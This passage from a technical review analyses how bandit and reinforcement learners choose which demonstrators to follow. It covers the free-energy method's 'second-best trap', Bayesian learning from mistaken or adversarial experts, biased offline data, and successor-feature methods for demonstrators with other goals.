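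Another option is to use the constant only when calculating scores and to draw actions from the unadjusted p, but the proof as written doesn't cover that version. Either change would remove only the loss caused by the constant. A full proof of logarithmic regret would also have to establish a limit on how long the learner can follow the wrong agent. Until then, the abstract's claim is best read as a description of the experimental curves. Most of these cover 2,000 trials, and an extra loss that grew steadily to 10 units over that span would be hard to see.

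## How well does the free-energy method handle each kind of demonstrator?

Mirzaei and colleagues ran most of their experiments, including the reference task, on ten-armed bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. Unless they say otherwise, each result averages at least 500 runs of 2,000 trials. They compared the free-energy learner with two other social methods, Target-UCB and OUCB, and with solo UCB and solo Thompson sampling. They also repeated the main tests on two harder tasks, in which the second-best arm has an average reward of 0.8 or 0.85 instead of 0.7.

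The comparison with the other social methods is a little uneven, because Mirzaei and colleagues tuned their own method by grid search but took the settings for Target-UCB and OUCB from the papers that introduced them. Thompson sampling has no settings to tune, so it is a fairer benchmark. Mirzaei and colleagues did not include the preference method of Karimian and colleagues, although Mirzaei is an author of both papers.

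### One demonstrator that never learns

With an optimal demonstrator, Target-UCB tended to do better than the free-energy method. The free-energy learner needs some evidence of its own before it can tell an expert from an opponent, and its estimate of the demonstrator's policy forms slowly, taking 24 trials to pass 0.5. If the learner only guessed during those trials, it would lose about 12 units of reward on the reference task, more than the 7 or 8 that Target-UCB should lose in total.

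Mirzaei and colleagues found that their method could perform as well as Target-UCB in this case with other settings. But a learner has reason to use those settings only if it already expects to meet an expert, and they can hurt its performance if the demonstrator is not one.

With a random demonstrator or an opponent, the free-energy learner did about as well as solo Thompson sampling. Target-UCB did badly because it depends on the demonstrator favouring the best arm. The free-energy learner should stop following an opponent after about two failed pulls, which would barely affect its results.

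A random demonstrator is harmless because following it is the same as acting alone, apart from some noise in the learner's estimate of its policy. If that estimate is flat, the candidate policy that the learner builds from it is the learner's own Thompson policy.

The sub-optimal demonstrator is harder to handle. The formulas suggest that the method could sometimes take a very long time to switch to Thompson sampling when no competent agent is present. Mirzaei and colleagues say that it switches quickly, and they describe its results with all four types of demonstrator as excellent.

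### Learners, groups and noise

The free-energy learner also beat solo Thompson sampling when its only companion was learning the same task, even with a weaker method. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that the weaker method still does better in some runs, and the social learner can use whichever of the two is ahead. Target-UCB improved only when the companion was better than UCB.

One of these companions, which used decaying epsilon-greedy, was a very noisy guide. Its chance of a random pull started at 0.9 and shrank by 0.1% per trial, so it was still 0.74 at trial 200 and 0.33 at trial 1,000.

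The free-energy learner did much better than Target-UCB and OUCB with the mixed group of three opponents, two random demonstrators and one useful agent, which was either optimal or an epsilon-greedy learner. When the useful agent was optimal, the learner did not follow any of the other five. The method scores each agent separately and takes the best score, so adding opponents doesn't reduce the useful agent's influence. This is good evidence that the method can cope with a hostile majority, but two random demonstrators are a mild test compared with the 100 that Karimian and colleagues used.

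Another group contained three epsilon-greedy learners, each with its own three arms. Only one learner had access to the best arm, so the other two could only settle on inferior ones. The free-energy learner gained considerably from watching this group in the first 200 trials, while Target-UCB and OUCB did not. This is probably the most realistic test, since the unhelpful agents were competent at their own tasks and became more consistent over time.

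The learner also watched the pair of demonstrators in which one declined as the other improved. Its free-energy scores tracked the change, which shows that they respond to a demonstrator's recent behaviour, but this responsiveness probably had little effect on reward. The two demonstrators were equally good at trial 500, when each took the best arm 55% of the time. The learner prefers its own policy to a demonstrator of that quality once its belief in the best arm passes about 0.5, and after 500 trials that belief would usually be well above 0.5.

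Mirzaei and colleagues then varied the difficulty of a two-armed task. One arm had an average reward of 0.5, and the gap between the arms ranged from 0 to 0.5. Social learning helped when a relevant agent was present. When the only other agent was an opponent, the free-energy learner still did well and Target-UCB did very badly. For small gaps, the differences between methods were clear over 10,000 trials but not over 200. This is expected, because with a gap of 0.05 even a learner that always pulls the wrong arm loses only 10 units in 200 trials, compared with 500 in 10,000.

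Finally, they replaced some of the observed actions with random other ones. The method still performed well. Its formulas suggest that this noise costs the learner some of an expert's help but doesn't make it trust any demonstrator more. If one observation in five is wrong, an optimal demonstrator looks less consistent, so the learner stops following it when its own belief in the best arm reaches about 0.70 instead of 0.87.

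### The second-best trap

The sub-optimal demonstrator is dangerous because it is nearly right. Suppose the learner on the reference task has ruled out eight arms and can't decide between the top two. Let x be its belief that the best arm is best, so that its belief in the second-best arm is 1 − x. With c = 0.5 and a settled estimate of the demonstrator, the two scores are

learner's own score = x³ + (1 − x)³

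sub-optimal demonstrator's score ≈ 0.748 × (1 − x)

where 0.748 is 0.865 squared. The demonstrator's score is higher whenever x is between about 0.14 and 0.61. At x = 0.5, for example, the demonstrator scores 0.37 and the learner 0.25.

The learner's policy then puts nearly all its probability on the demonstrator's arm. If the learner's belief is evenly split, it will try the best arm about once in 3,300 trials, which is more trials than the whole experiment contains. This rate is calculated from the formulas, not measured.

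A learner that follows an opponent soon detects it, because the opponent's arm keeps failing. But the second-best arm succeeds 70% of the time, so pulling it only makes the learner surer that the arm's average is 0.7. The learner is still unsure about the best arm, which it has almost stopped pulling.

The table shows what happens to a learner that knows the second-best arm's average is 0.7 and has ruled out the other eight arms. Its belief x is then the probability that the best arm's average is above 0.7, given the learner's record on that arm.

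| Record on the best arm | x | What the learner does | Average wait for the next pull of the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 wins, 1 loss | 0.09 | Acts alone | 11 trials |
| 1 win, 1 loss | 0.22 | Follows | 12,000 trials |
| 2 wins, 1 loss | 0.35 | Follows | 6,200 trials |
| 1 win, 0 losses | 0.51 | Follows | 3,200 trials |
| 4 wins, 1 loss | 0.58 | Follows | 2,400 trials |
| 2 wins, 0 losses | 0.66 | Acts alone | 1.5 trials |
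| 5 wins, 1 loss | 0.67 | Acts alone | 1.5 trials |

A learner whose only pull of the best arm failed is in a better position than one that has won on it four times out of five. The first learner is so sure of the second-best arm that it scores its own policy above the demonstrator's, and its own policy still tries the best arm now and then. But if the next try succeeds, its record becomes one win and one loss, and it starts copying the demonstrator and stops pulling the best arm. A learner that starts out doubting the best arm has to pass through the middle of the table to become confident in it, and it can't do that without pulling the arm.

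A learner that knows less about the arms can also follow the demonstrator too often. Suppose it knows that the demonstrator's arm has an average of 0.7 and has never tried the other nine. It gives that arm only a 4% chance of being the best, but the other 96% is divided among nine arms, so the demonstrator still gets the higher score, 0.030 against 0.011. The learner would try something new about once in 140 trials. This is an extreme case, because in practice the learner will have tried several arms before its estimate of the demonstrator settles.

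How often real runs get trapped depends on those early trials. A learner can avoid the trap by finding the best arm quickly, while its estimate of the demonstrator is still weak. A learner that is trapped for nearly all of a 2,000-trial run loses close to 400 units. If this happened in one run out of ten, it would add about 40 units to the average loss, which would be hard to reconcile with the excellent results that Mirzaei and colleagues describe. One trapped run in a hundred would add about 4 units and could easily go unnoticed.

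They do acknowledge a milder form of the problem. They say that when another agent's favourite arm is the learner's second-best, the learner leans towards that agent "for some trials" before it has enough experience to rely on itself. They add that the method needs improvement for groups in which everyone else's favourite arm is inferior for the learner, although it still did much better than its rivals there.

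The paper's test with an optimal, a sub-optimal and an epsilon-greedy agent together shows a similar pattern. The learner often followed the sub-optimal agent in the early trials, and stopped once it had confidently identified the best arm. When the optimal agent is present, the learner switches to it as soon as x passes 0.5, which narrows the dangerous range of x from 0.14–0.61 to 0.14–0.50.

The two-armed experiment is also relevant to the trap, because the opponent there always takes the second-best arm. The learner is again vulnerable when its belief is between about 0.08 and 0.64. But the method's smoothing spreads its 15% over two arms instead of ten, so a learner with evenly split beliefs tries the better arm about once in 150 trials. With ten arms the wait is about 22 times as long, so good results on two arms are weak evidence of how well the method handles ten.

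The wait also depends heavily on c. For the learner with two wins and one loss, the wait falls from 6,200 trials to about 110 if c is 1, but the learner loses its early preference for consistent demonstrators. If c is 0.25, the wait rises to about 20 million trials, so a learner that lowers c because it has been told to expect an expert may never stop following an agent that is only second-best.

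Noise instead narrows the dangerous range, to between 0.36 and 0.48 if one observation in five is wrong. The trap depends on the demonstrator looking almost perfectly consistent, so a learner may do better when its observations are slightly noisy.

### Would softer selection help?

The learner now always adopts the candidate policy with the lowest free energy, even when the margin is narrow. Mirzaei and colleagues suggest a soft choice instead, which would sometimes pick agents with slightly higher free energy. Karimian and colleagues' learner already chooses whom to follow this way, using a softmax over preferences.

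In the simplest version, the learner would pick each agent with a probability proportional to its score Z. In the evenly split case above, it would pick itself 40% of the time and try the best arm in half of those trials. It would therefore try the best arm once in five trials instead of once in 3,300, and would soon find out that this arm is better.

The drawback of a soft choice is that the learner would also sometimes follow agents it has good reason to ignore. With strong evidence about the best arm, its own score is 0.73 and an opponent's is 0.0021. A single opponent would rarely be picked, but 100 of them would together get about 22% of the picks. Always taking the top score avoids this, which is a large part of why the method does so well in mixed groups. To keep that advantage, a soft choice would have to favor the top score more strongly as evidence accumulates.

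Reserving a few trials for the learner's own policy might be a better fix. If it acted alone on one trial in 20 whatever the scores, a learner with evenly split beliefs would try the best arm about once in 40 trials, however many opponents it faced. Jha and colleagues tried something similar with groups of language-model agents, blocking observation on a random 15% of turns and making the agent pull an arm that it had neither tried nor seen. The social groups still did no better than solo ones, but those agents had other difficulties, such as running out of tokens, so the result is weak evidence about how a free-energy learner would do.

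Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, describe what looks like another case of learners settling for second-best. Their learner could ask five teachers how to reach a goal in a grid, and in 93% of its selections it chose the teacher trained with the smallest reward for getting there. They interpret this as a preference for consistency over high reward.

A simpler explanation is that the learner always chose the teacher with the highest total reward so far, so whichever teacher got ahead first stayed ahead as long as it kept earning reward. The favoured teacher's advice may not have been worse than the others', because all five teachers had the same goal and a penalty for every step, which made the shortest route best for each of them. The experiment is a reasonable warning about hard selection that depends on its own earlier results, but it doesn't show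 that learners prefer bad advice.

### What the experiments left out

None of the demonstrators in these tests adapted to mislead the learner. In groups whose members recommend arms to one another, a single malicious member can cancel the whole benefit of cooperating if there is no defence, according to *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022). The defence in *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) is to block anyone whose recommended arm does badly, for longer each time. A bad recommendation at trial 10 leads to a block until trial 100, and another at trial 100 leads to a block until trial 10,000. This works even against members that recommend good arms at first to build trust.

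A free-energy learner keeps no record of past advice, so an opponent can't use earlier advice to build trust. The learner also can't block a demonstrator that keeps giving bad advice, but it should waste only a few pulls on each of the nine bad arms. A clever opponent would do far more damage by always choosing the second-best arm. Blocking wouldn't help much then, because that arm looks good until the learner has found a better one.

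Mirzaei and colleagues also left out groups with several social learners because of their complexity. The second-best trap could arise in such groups even without a non-learner. If two free-energy learners both settled on the second-best arm for a while, each would see the other choosing it consistently and treat that as a reason to continue.

Evidence from other methods is mixed. In Lupu and colleagues' tests, networks of Target-UCB learners did better than solo UCB. But when Jha and colleagues let language-model agents write, revise and copy instructions for solving tasks, most agents' final instructions traced back to only one or two of the group's first revisions, because copying had spread a few early discoveries at the expense of independent ones.

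The learner would adapt slowly to changing rewards because its beliefs count old results as much as new ones. If the best arm suddenly became the worst after 1,000 good pulls, the learner would keep pulling it for about 300 trials, and would be as slow to notice the change as a learner that judges a demonstrator by its plain average. An optimal demonstrator would switch arms immediately, but the learner would ignore it for most of those trials because the demonstrator's new choice conflicts with the learner's outdated beliefs.

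A social learner can cope with some change if it has better information, such as its peers' payoffs, which make a change much easier to notice. In simulations by Jha and colleagues, a UCB-based social learner with this information kept its advantage over solo UCB when payoffs changed every 25 rounds. The advantage weakened only when payoffs changed every 10 rounds.

Using bad demonstrators as a guide to what to avoid is also untested. Mirzaei and colleagues think the free-energy formula could include a penalty for resembling certain policies, but the learner would first need another measure, such as expected reward, to decide which policies are harmful. This would help little on the reference task but more in one where a single bad action does serious damage, because the learner could avoid the action without trying it.

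## How should a Bayesian learner treat an expert that may be mistaken or hostile?

A free-energy learner can quickly stop following an opponent partly because it never uses demonstrators' actions to update its beliefs about the arms. A Bayesian learner can instead treat an expert's behaviour as evidence about the world, alongside its own rewards. This makes fuller use of the evidence, but it requires an assumption about how the expert behaves, which EXP4 does not need. If that assumption is wrong, the learner's beliefs will be wrong too.

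*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach in a different setting, where the learner sees the result of each of the expert's pulls, including the reward, but not which arm the expert pulled.

### Learning from an expert's results

The learner starts with a set of possible worlds and a probability for each. Each world specifies the reward distribution of every arm. At first the learner assumes that the expert always takes the best arm. It therefore multiplies each world's probability by the chance that the best arm in that world would produce the expert's results, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With unlimited results, the only worlds left are those whose best arm has the same reward distribution as the expert's results.

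For example, suppose there are two equally likely worlds:

| | Arm A's average | Arm B's average | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| World 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | B |

If the expert gets nine rewards in ten pulls, the odds in favour of World 1 are (0.9/0.6)⁹ × (0.1/0.4), or about 9.6 to 1. The learner can be fairly confident that A is the better arm, although it has pulled neither arm and doesn't know which one the expert pulled.

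Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved that a Thompson sampler that starts from these updated beliefs has an expected regret of at most

C × √(T × (H − I))

where C depends on the problem and H is the entropy of the learner's original belief about which arm is best. I is the mutual information between the expert's data and the best arm, which means the amount by which the learner expects the data to reduce that entropy. If the data are certain to identify the best arm, the bound falls to zero. Because of the square root, data that remove half the uncertainty lower the bound by only 29%. The result is an average over the worlds that the learner considers possible, and it requires the expert to be optimal.

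An expert's results are useless if the best arm has the same reward distribution in every possible world. This is true of the reference task if the learner knows the ten average rewards but not which arm has which. The best arm's average reward is 0.9 in every arrangement, so the results would not show which arm is best, whereas seeing a single action by a demonstrator known to be optimal would.

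In a second version, the expert and the learner play at the same time, and the learner can process only one result per trial, its own or the expert's. It chooses the result with the higher expected information about the best arm. The main tests used 500 possible worlds with 50 arms each. When the arms' payoffs differed slightly from world to world, this learner's regret at trial 2,000 was 12% and 8% lower than that of two learners that each used a single source. When the best arm paid the same in every world, the learner correctly used only its own results.

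### When the expert is wrong

Jarne Ornia and colleagues then consider two kinds of bad expert. A mistaken expert sometimes gives a result from the best arm and otherwise from another arm at random. An adversarial expert mixes good results with results from a false world, which is chosen so that a learner who believed in it would pull the arm that is actually worst.

With enough data, a learner that trusts either expert will settle on the world whose best arm comes closest to producing the results it has seen. If bad results are rare, this is still the true world, though the learner takes longer to find it. If an adversary supplies too many bad results, the learner becomes what Jarne Ornia and colleagues call "confidently wrong": it settles on the false world and keeps losing reward at a constant rate.

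The experiments fit this account. When the expert gave results from randomly chosen arms but never from the best one, the learner did no better than with no expert. When the expert was mostly adversarial, the learner had higher regret than with no expert. This is probably because random errors, spread over 49 arms, don't consistently support any one false world, while an adversary's errors all support the same one. Crowds of random agents differ from crowds of opponents in much the same way.

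To decide when to trust an expert, the learner can hold beliefs about the expert's policy as well as about the world. Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that this policy is fixed, which makes the expert a non-learner, and that the expert can't invent results. For each combination of a world and a policy, the chance of a result is

sum over arms of (probability that the expert pulls the arm × chance that the arm gives this result in that world)

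The learner keeps a large sample of such combinations and gives more weight to those that predicted the results well. It then compares the two sources as before, but its estimate of what it can learn from the expert now accounts for its doubts about the expert.

They tested this with an expert that took the best arm half the time and otherwise chose at random. In one set of worlds, the best arm always gave the same outcome, a payoff of 2. A learner that trusted the expert completely had high regret throughout, because the first time the expert produced any other outcome, the learner gave the true world a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise it again.

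The learner that modelled the expert avoided this by relying on its own results, which was safe but may have missed an opportunity. About half of the expert's results would have been 2, compared with about 1% in any other world, so a handful of them should have been enough to identify the true world. If the learner initially considered all policies equally likely, it would have expected to learn less from an unknown arm's result than from its own pull. It might then have ignored the expert from the start and never found out how useful the expert was, much as a master algorithm can give a promising method too little data.

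The experiment therefore shows that the learner can protect itself from a half-reliable expert, but not that it can make good use of one. The experiment also didn't test the trust model against the adversarial expert, which violates the model's assumptions by inventing results.

### Why false information is worse than none

An expert can mislead a learner without inventing anything. Suppose World 1 from the table above is the true one and the expert always pulls arm B, which gives a reward 60% of the time. The learner assumes that the expert is pulling the best arm, so it wrongly infers that it is in World 2, where the best arm has that reward rate.

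After 20 such results, 12 of them rewarded, the odds are about 500 to 1 in favour of World 2. A Thompson sampler would therefore try arm A about once in 500 trials, and would lose about 150 units of reward before first trying it. Pulling arm B can't correct the mistake, because B has a 0.6 chance of reward in both worlds. With no expert, the learner would have started at even odds and tried A on about half of its first trials.

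The damage is much smaller if the learner allows for a bad expert. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the expert always pulls the worse arm. A long run of 60% rewards could then come from World 2 with a good expert or World 1 with a bad one. The results are equally likely in both cases, so the probability of World 1 never settles below 10%, however many results the expert provides. The learner tries arm A after about ten trials on average, losing 3 units, and a reward from A triples the odds of World 1.

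The same thing happens when a learner's false belief comes from another source. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes an example in which safe arms yield a reward half the time and risky arms may yield one three-quarters of the time. The learner wrongly believes that each risky arm has only a 1/T² chance of being good, or one in four million for 2,000 trials. It will probably never try one, so if a risky arm is good, the learner loses an average of a quarter of a unit of reward per trial. In simulations for *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025), Thompson samplers with a wrong model also settled on false beliefs and lost reward at a constant rate.

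A small error in the starting beliefs does limited harm. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) proves that the reward lost over T trials is at most of order T² × ε, ignoring logarithms, where ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the right and wrong priors give to any event. The bound is useful only for very small errors, because at 2,000 trials, leaving constants aside, it exceeds all the reward available once ε passes 1/2,000.

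How well a learner recovers from bad advice depends mostly on whether following the advice produces evidence against it. If an expert falsely recommends a bad arm, the learner pulls that arm and sees its low rewards. Suppose a learner on the reference task assigns a one-in-a-million probability to its demonstrator being an opponent and the remaining probability to its being optimal. If it copies an actual opponent, it needs only about seven pulls to reach even odds between the two, and loses about 6 units. A learner that assigned the opponent a probability of exactly zero would copy it forever. False discouragement is harder to correct because the learner avoids the good arm and so never sees its rewards.

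### Past data that may be biased

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, proved that in a related setting no method can use information when it is good and lose nothing when it is bad. Their learner starts with past rewards for each arm, such as sales figures from another country, but the average rewards may have been different when the data were collected.

The proof compares two worlds with identical past data, in which arm 1 looks slightly better than arm 2. The data are accurate in the first world, but arm 2 is now slightly better in the second. To improve on UCB in the first world, a policy has to pull arm 2 so rarely that its observations can't distinguish the two worlds, and it then does badly in the second. For instance, if the gap in the first world is T^(−1/4), UCB's regret there is of order T^(1/4) × ln T. Any policy whose regret in the first world grows at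 a lower power of T must have regret of order T^(3/4) or more in a suitably chosen second world, whereas UCB's worst-case regret is about √T. More past data wouldn't help, because the result holds even if the learner knows the old averages exactly.

The theorem is about how fast regret grows, so it doesn't mean that UCB is the best solo method. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) later found similar limits for finding the best arm with few pulls, and *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) found them for setting prices.

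The learner can do better if it knows a limit V on how far each arm's old average can be from its current one. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, calculates two optimistic scores for each arm. The first is the ordinary UCB score from new rewards. The second pools old and new rewards, which makes the exploration bonus smaller, but adds V times the share of those rewards that are old. Both scores are very likely to be at or above the arm's true average, so MIN-UCB keeps the lower one for each arm and pulls the arm whose kept score is highest. If V is large, the ordinary score is lower and the algorithm behaves like UCB.

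In the regret bound, each old reward from an inferior arm saves an amount equal to

gap × (1 − (V + old average − current average) / gap)²

or nothing if the fraction is 1 or more. On the reference task, the second-best arm has a gap of 0.2. If V is 0.05 and the old data are in fact accurate, each old reward keeps 56% of the value it would have if the learner knew it was accurate. If V is 0.2, it is worth nothing.

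The direction of the bias also matters. When V is 0.05, old data that make this arm look 0.05 worse than it is keep their full value, because they help the learner reject it. Data that make it look 0.05 better keep only 25% of their value. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) bases its method on measuring this direction.

### What carries over to watching actions

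The central argument of the impossibility result also applies to a learner that sees only actions. Suppose an optimal demonstrator on the reference task keeps pulling an arm with an average reward of 0.9. If any other arm had an average reward slightly above 0.9, the same behavior would be sub-optimal. The demonstrator's actions are identical in both cases, so the learner can tell the cases apart only by pulling the other arm.

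A learner that wants its regret to grow slowly with every type of demonstrator must therefore keep testing all nine other arms. In the long run, it has to test them as often as the Lai-Robbins result requires of a solo learner, so its regret can't grow more slowly than about 6.2 × ln T, even if its demonstrator is optimal. It can still lose less reward in the early trials. Target-UCB avoids the regret from this repeated testing when the demonstrator is optimal, but as a result it fails with a sub-optimal one.

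The formula for the savings doesn't apply here, because an action has no average reward to compare with the current one. The closest equivalent to V would be a limit on how much worse the demonstrator's favourite arm can be than the best arm. If the learner knew that this difference was at most 0.1 and found that the favourite yields 0.7, it could conclude that no arm yields more than 0.8.

A learner could also find out more by seeing a demonstrator's rewards as well as its actions. It could recognise an opponent because the opponent would get almost no reward. A learner whose favourite arm gives a reward of 0.7 would know to keep looking if it saw an expert getting 0.9, which would help it avoid staying stuck on the second-best arm.

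A Bayesian learner can update on an expert's actions as well as its rewards. *Leveraging Demonstrations to Improve Online Learning* (Hao, Jain and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that starts with a record of both. The paper describes the expert's competence with two numbers, knowledgeability (how accurately it knows the arms' values) and deliberateness (how consistently it picks the arm it thinks is best). With ten demonstrations, a learner that used only the recorded rewards gained little over ordinary Thompson sampling. A learner that also used the expert's choices had much lower regret, and it gained more from more competent experts.

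A learner can estimate deliberateness from how varied the expert's actions are, but Hao and colleagues say that knowledgeability is "not quite 'estimable'" from a single task. Their learner still performed well with moderately wrong values for both. The model assumes that the expert's errors are random and never systematically reversed, so it cannot represent a hostile expert.

### When to copy, ignore or avoid

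A learner that allows for opponents can avoid the demonstrator's arm, as well as copy or ignore the demonstrator. Consider a bandit with only the best, second-best and worst arms of the reference task, whose average rewards are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.05. The learner knows these averages but not which arm has which, and it has seen a demonstrator pull one arm several times in a row. The table shows each arm's expected reward on the next trial.

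| Optimal | Sub-optimal | Opponent | Demonstrator's arm | Either other arm | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.48 | Copy |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.55 | 0.55 | Ignore |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.725 | Avoid |

The learner should also ignore a random demonstrator, or any demonstrator at all once its own rewards have identified the best arm.

One or two failures can change these decisions. If the learner in the first row copies the demonstrator and gets no reward, the probability that the demonstrator is an opponent rises from 20% to 61%. The demonstrator's arm is then worth 0.34 and the others 0.65, so the learner should switch from copying to avoiding. The learner in the last row can discover its mistake without trying the demonstrator's arm. If it tries each of the other arms once and both fail, the probability of an opponent falls from 80% to 39%,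 and all three arms are worth about the same.

A learner that is sure it is watching an opponent can raise its expected reward on this bandit from 0.55 to 0.80 by avoiding one arm, but avoiding one arm out of ten gains it far less. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) studied the most favourable case, in which simulated trainers told a Pac-Man player whether each move was right or wrong. Once the learner had estimated each trainer's reliability, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because there were only two possible answers. When the learner instead assumed that every trainer was right 80% of the time, the unreliable ones severely harmed its learning.

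A learner with no rewards of its own needs another way to tell good sources from reversed ones. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train a model on experts' comparisons between pairs of behaviours and give each expert a trust score, which is negative if the model should reverse that expert's answers. Changing the sign of every score and of the learned rewards leaves every prediction unchanged, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's two minus signs cancel. The method therefore relies on good experts outnumbering hostile ones. It found the right direction in all 200 runs with three good experts and one hostile one, but in none with one good expert and three hostile ones.

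The learner also came to give little weight to an expert that reversed its answers only some of the time, rather than flipping that expert's answers. A social learner doesn't need most experts to be reliable, because it has its own rewards.

A learner should be very reluctant to permanently rule out the arm that a suspected opponent chooses. On the reference task, ruling it out saves only about 3 units over 2,000 trials if the demonstrator is an opponent, but loses at least 400 if the demonstrator is optimal, because that arm is then the best one. If those are the only two possibilities, the learner would have to be more than 99% sure that the demonstrator is an opponent for this to be worthwhile. It does better to keep the arm available and avoid it only while its own estimate of the arm's value is low.

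## Does selective following work in tasks with many steps?

In a bandit, each pull gives its reward immediately and has no effect on later pulls. In driving, a maze or a video game, an action changes what the agent can do next, and its reward may come much later. Selective following has worked in several experiments on such tasks, but none of them included a demonstrator that always takes the worst action.

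### What delayed effects change

If a task has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward, a learner guessing at random finds that sequence on average once in 1,024 attempts, while an optimal demonstrator shows it in one. A good demonstrator can therefore prevent a much larger loss of reward than on the reference task, where a learner exploring alone loses only a few dozen units.

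Bad demonstrators are harder to detect when a task has many steps. On the reference task, a learner can drop an opponent after two failed pulls. Here each test takes ten actions, and a failure shows only that at least one of them was wrong. A demonstrator that is right at nine steps gets no reward, just like one that is wrong at all ten, so a learner that rated demonstrators only by the final reward would discard both. But the first is very useful, because a learner that copies it and changes one action at a time will find the rewarded sequence within ten attempts.

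The learner therefore has to judge a demonstrator separately in each situation, or *state*. A demonstrator may act optimally in some states and as an opponent in others. It may also have a different goal from the learner's, which makes it a good guide only until their routes diverge. The demonstrator's first move may be good only for an agent that can carry out the rest of the plan.

Checking advice isn't always worth the effort. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) points out that even a reliable partner's work may need checking if an error would have serious consequences, and that checking an unreliable partner's work is of little use if the result can't change the decision.

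### Learning to use experts through prediction

Reinforcement learning, the standard approach to these tasks, makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. In a simple version, the change in each action's probability is proportional to the total reward that followed it. If a learner watches an expert open a locked door but earns no reward itself during that episode (one attempt at the task), the update is zero and the learner gains nothing from what it saw.

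*Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) solved this by giving the learner's neural network a second task, predicting the next image it would see. If an expert unexpectedly opens a door, the prediction is wrong, and the network has to improve its representation of doors and experts even without a reward. This task does not require the learner to copy the expert.

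The test used a grid with three identical-looking goal tiles that an agent had to visit in a hidden order. The first tile always gave a reward of 1. Each later tile gave 1 if it was the right one and −1.5 if it was wrong. A guess at the second tile is right half the time, so it earns −0.25 on average, and every agent trained alone learned to stop after the first tile. Agents trained beside experts but without the prediction task did the same. With the prediction task, agents in most of the five runs did better than the experts. These agents waited while an expert found the order and took the penalties for wrong guesses, and then followed the expert.

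The results were weaker with less skilled experts. These experts had frozen networks, so they didn't improve from one episode to the next, although they could still react to penalties within an episode. The learners beat agents trained alone, but they surpassed the experts in only one run in five.

Random demonstrators did little harm. When Ndousse and colleagues added two randomly moving agents to a maze with skilled agents, the social learners still beat the other methods. But these learners had trained with a helpful cue. In the original task, agents turned from red to blue as they earned rewards and back to red after a penalty. A learner that can't see any sign of others' rewards would find it harder to tell experts from random agents.

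Removing the experts revealed a bigger problem. One learner that always trained with experts present could at first solve the task alone, but after about 500,000 episodes it had come to depend on them and stopped exploring when they were absent. After its training changed to 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts, it did better alone than agents that had only trained alone. These results come from a single run, so it's unclear how reliably the remedy works.

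The method has no explicit rule for when to stop following. The learner gradually finds out from its rewards when following helps, which is slow, since one training run took about 375 million steps. The learner also needs an incentive to follow. When wrong tiles carried no penalty, the agents didn't learn to rely on experts. Ndousse and colleagues left the case of experts with different goals to future work.

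### Using demonstrators with other goals

*PsiPhi-Learning* (Filos, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for learning from demonstrators whose goals the learner doesn't know. It separates where a demonstrator's behaviour leads from how much the learner would value the result.

Suppose a learner in a coin game gains 1 for each red coin and loses 1 for each green one. From the current state, one demonstrator collects three red coins and one green coin on average, while another collects four green coins and no red ones. The first demonstrator's policy is worth 2 to the learner and the second's is worth −4. The learner should follow the first demonstrator if its own policy is worth less than 2, even if that demonstrator has no interest in red coins.

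The real method learns which quantities to count instead of starting with a list of coins. For each demonstrator, it estimates *successor features*, which are the expected future totals of these quantities, with later steps counting for less. It assumes that the demonstrator mostly takes actions that serve some goal, and looks for a goal and totals that explain the demonstrator's choices. The totals at each step must also equal the quantities counted at that step plus the discounted totals from the next step. The learner works out its own goal from its own rewards.

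This partly avoids the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, of telling an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises the negative of that reward, because the learner only needs to know where the behaviour leads.

At each step, the learner estimates the value of every action under every policy, including its own, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore stops following a demonstrator as soon as another policy looks better in the current state, and can follow it again later. The learner keeps two sets of estimates and acts pessimistically to avoid relying on inflated ones.

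Filos and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with three kinds of traffic:

- When the other cars had the learner's goal, pure imitation learned fastest and the new method was competitive.
- When the other cars didn't move, imitation did very badly, but the new method did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.
- When the other cars preferred different speeds, lanes and following distances, the new method clearly did best.

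They call the second case "adversarial", but a parked car is a much easier test than an opponent that reliably chooses the worst action. The second case does show that the learner can fall back on its own experience when the demonstrators are useless. Each result comes from only three runs.

The mix of demonstrators was harder in FruitBot, a video game in which the learner had to collect fruit and avoid other objects. One demonstrator collected both, one collected the other objects and avoided fruit, and one acted at random. The learner still beat ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation. This is encouraging because one demonstrator's goal was nearly the reverse of the learner's, but the experiment didn't measure how each demonstrator affected the result.

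The learner can follow recordings instead of live demonstrators. In the coin game, it used recordings of agents that collected either red or green coins. When its goal changed to collecting one colour and avoiding the other, it scored 0.2 out of 1 before any practice and 1 after a single episode. The comparison imitation method scored 0 at both points and needed up to 100 episodes to reach 1.

There is also a bound on how much the learner loses by using the demonstrators' policies on a new goal without further learning. If its estimates are perfect, the loss is at most

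2/(1 − γ) × (largest feature size) × (distance to the nearest demonstrator's goal)

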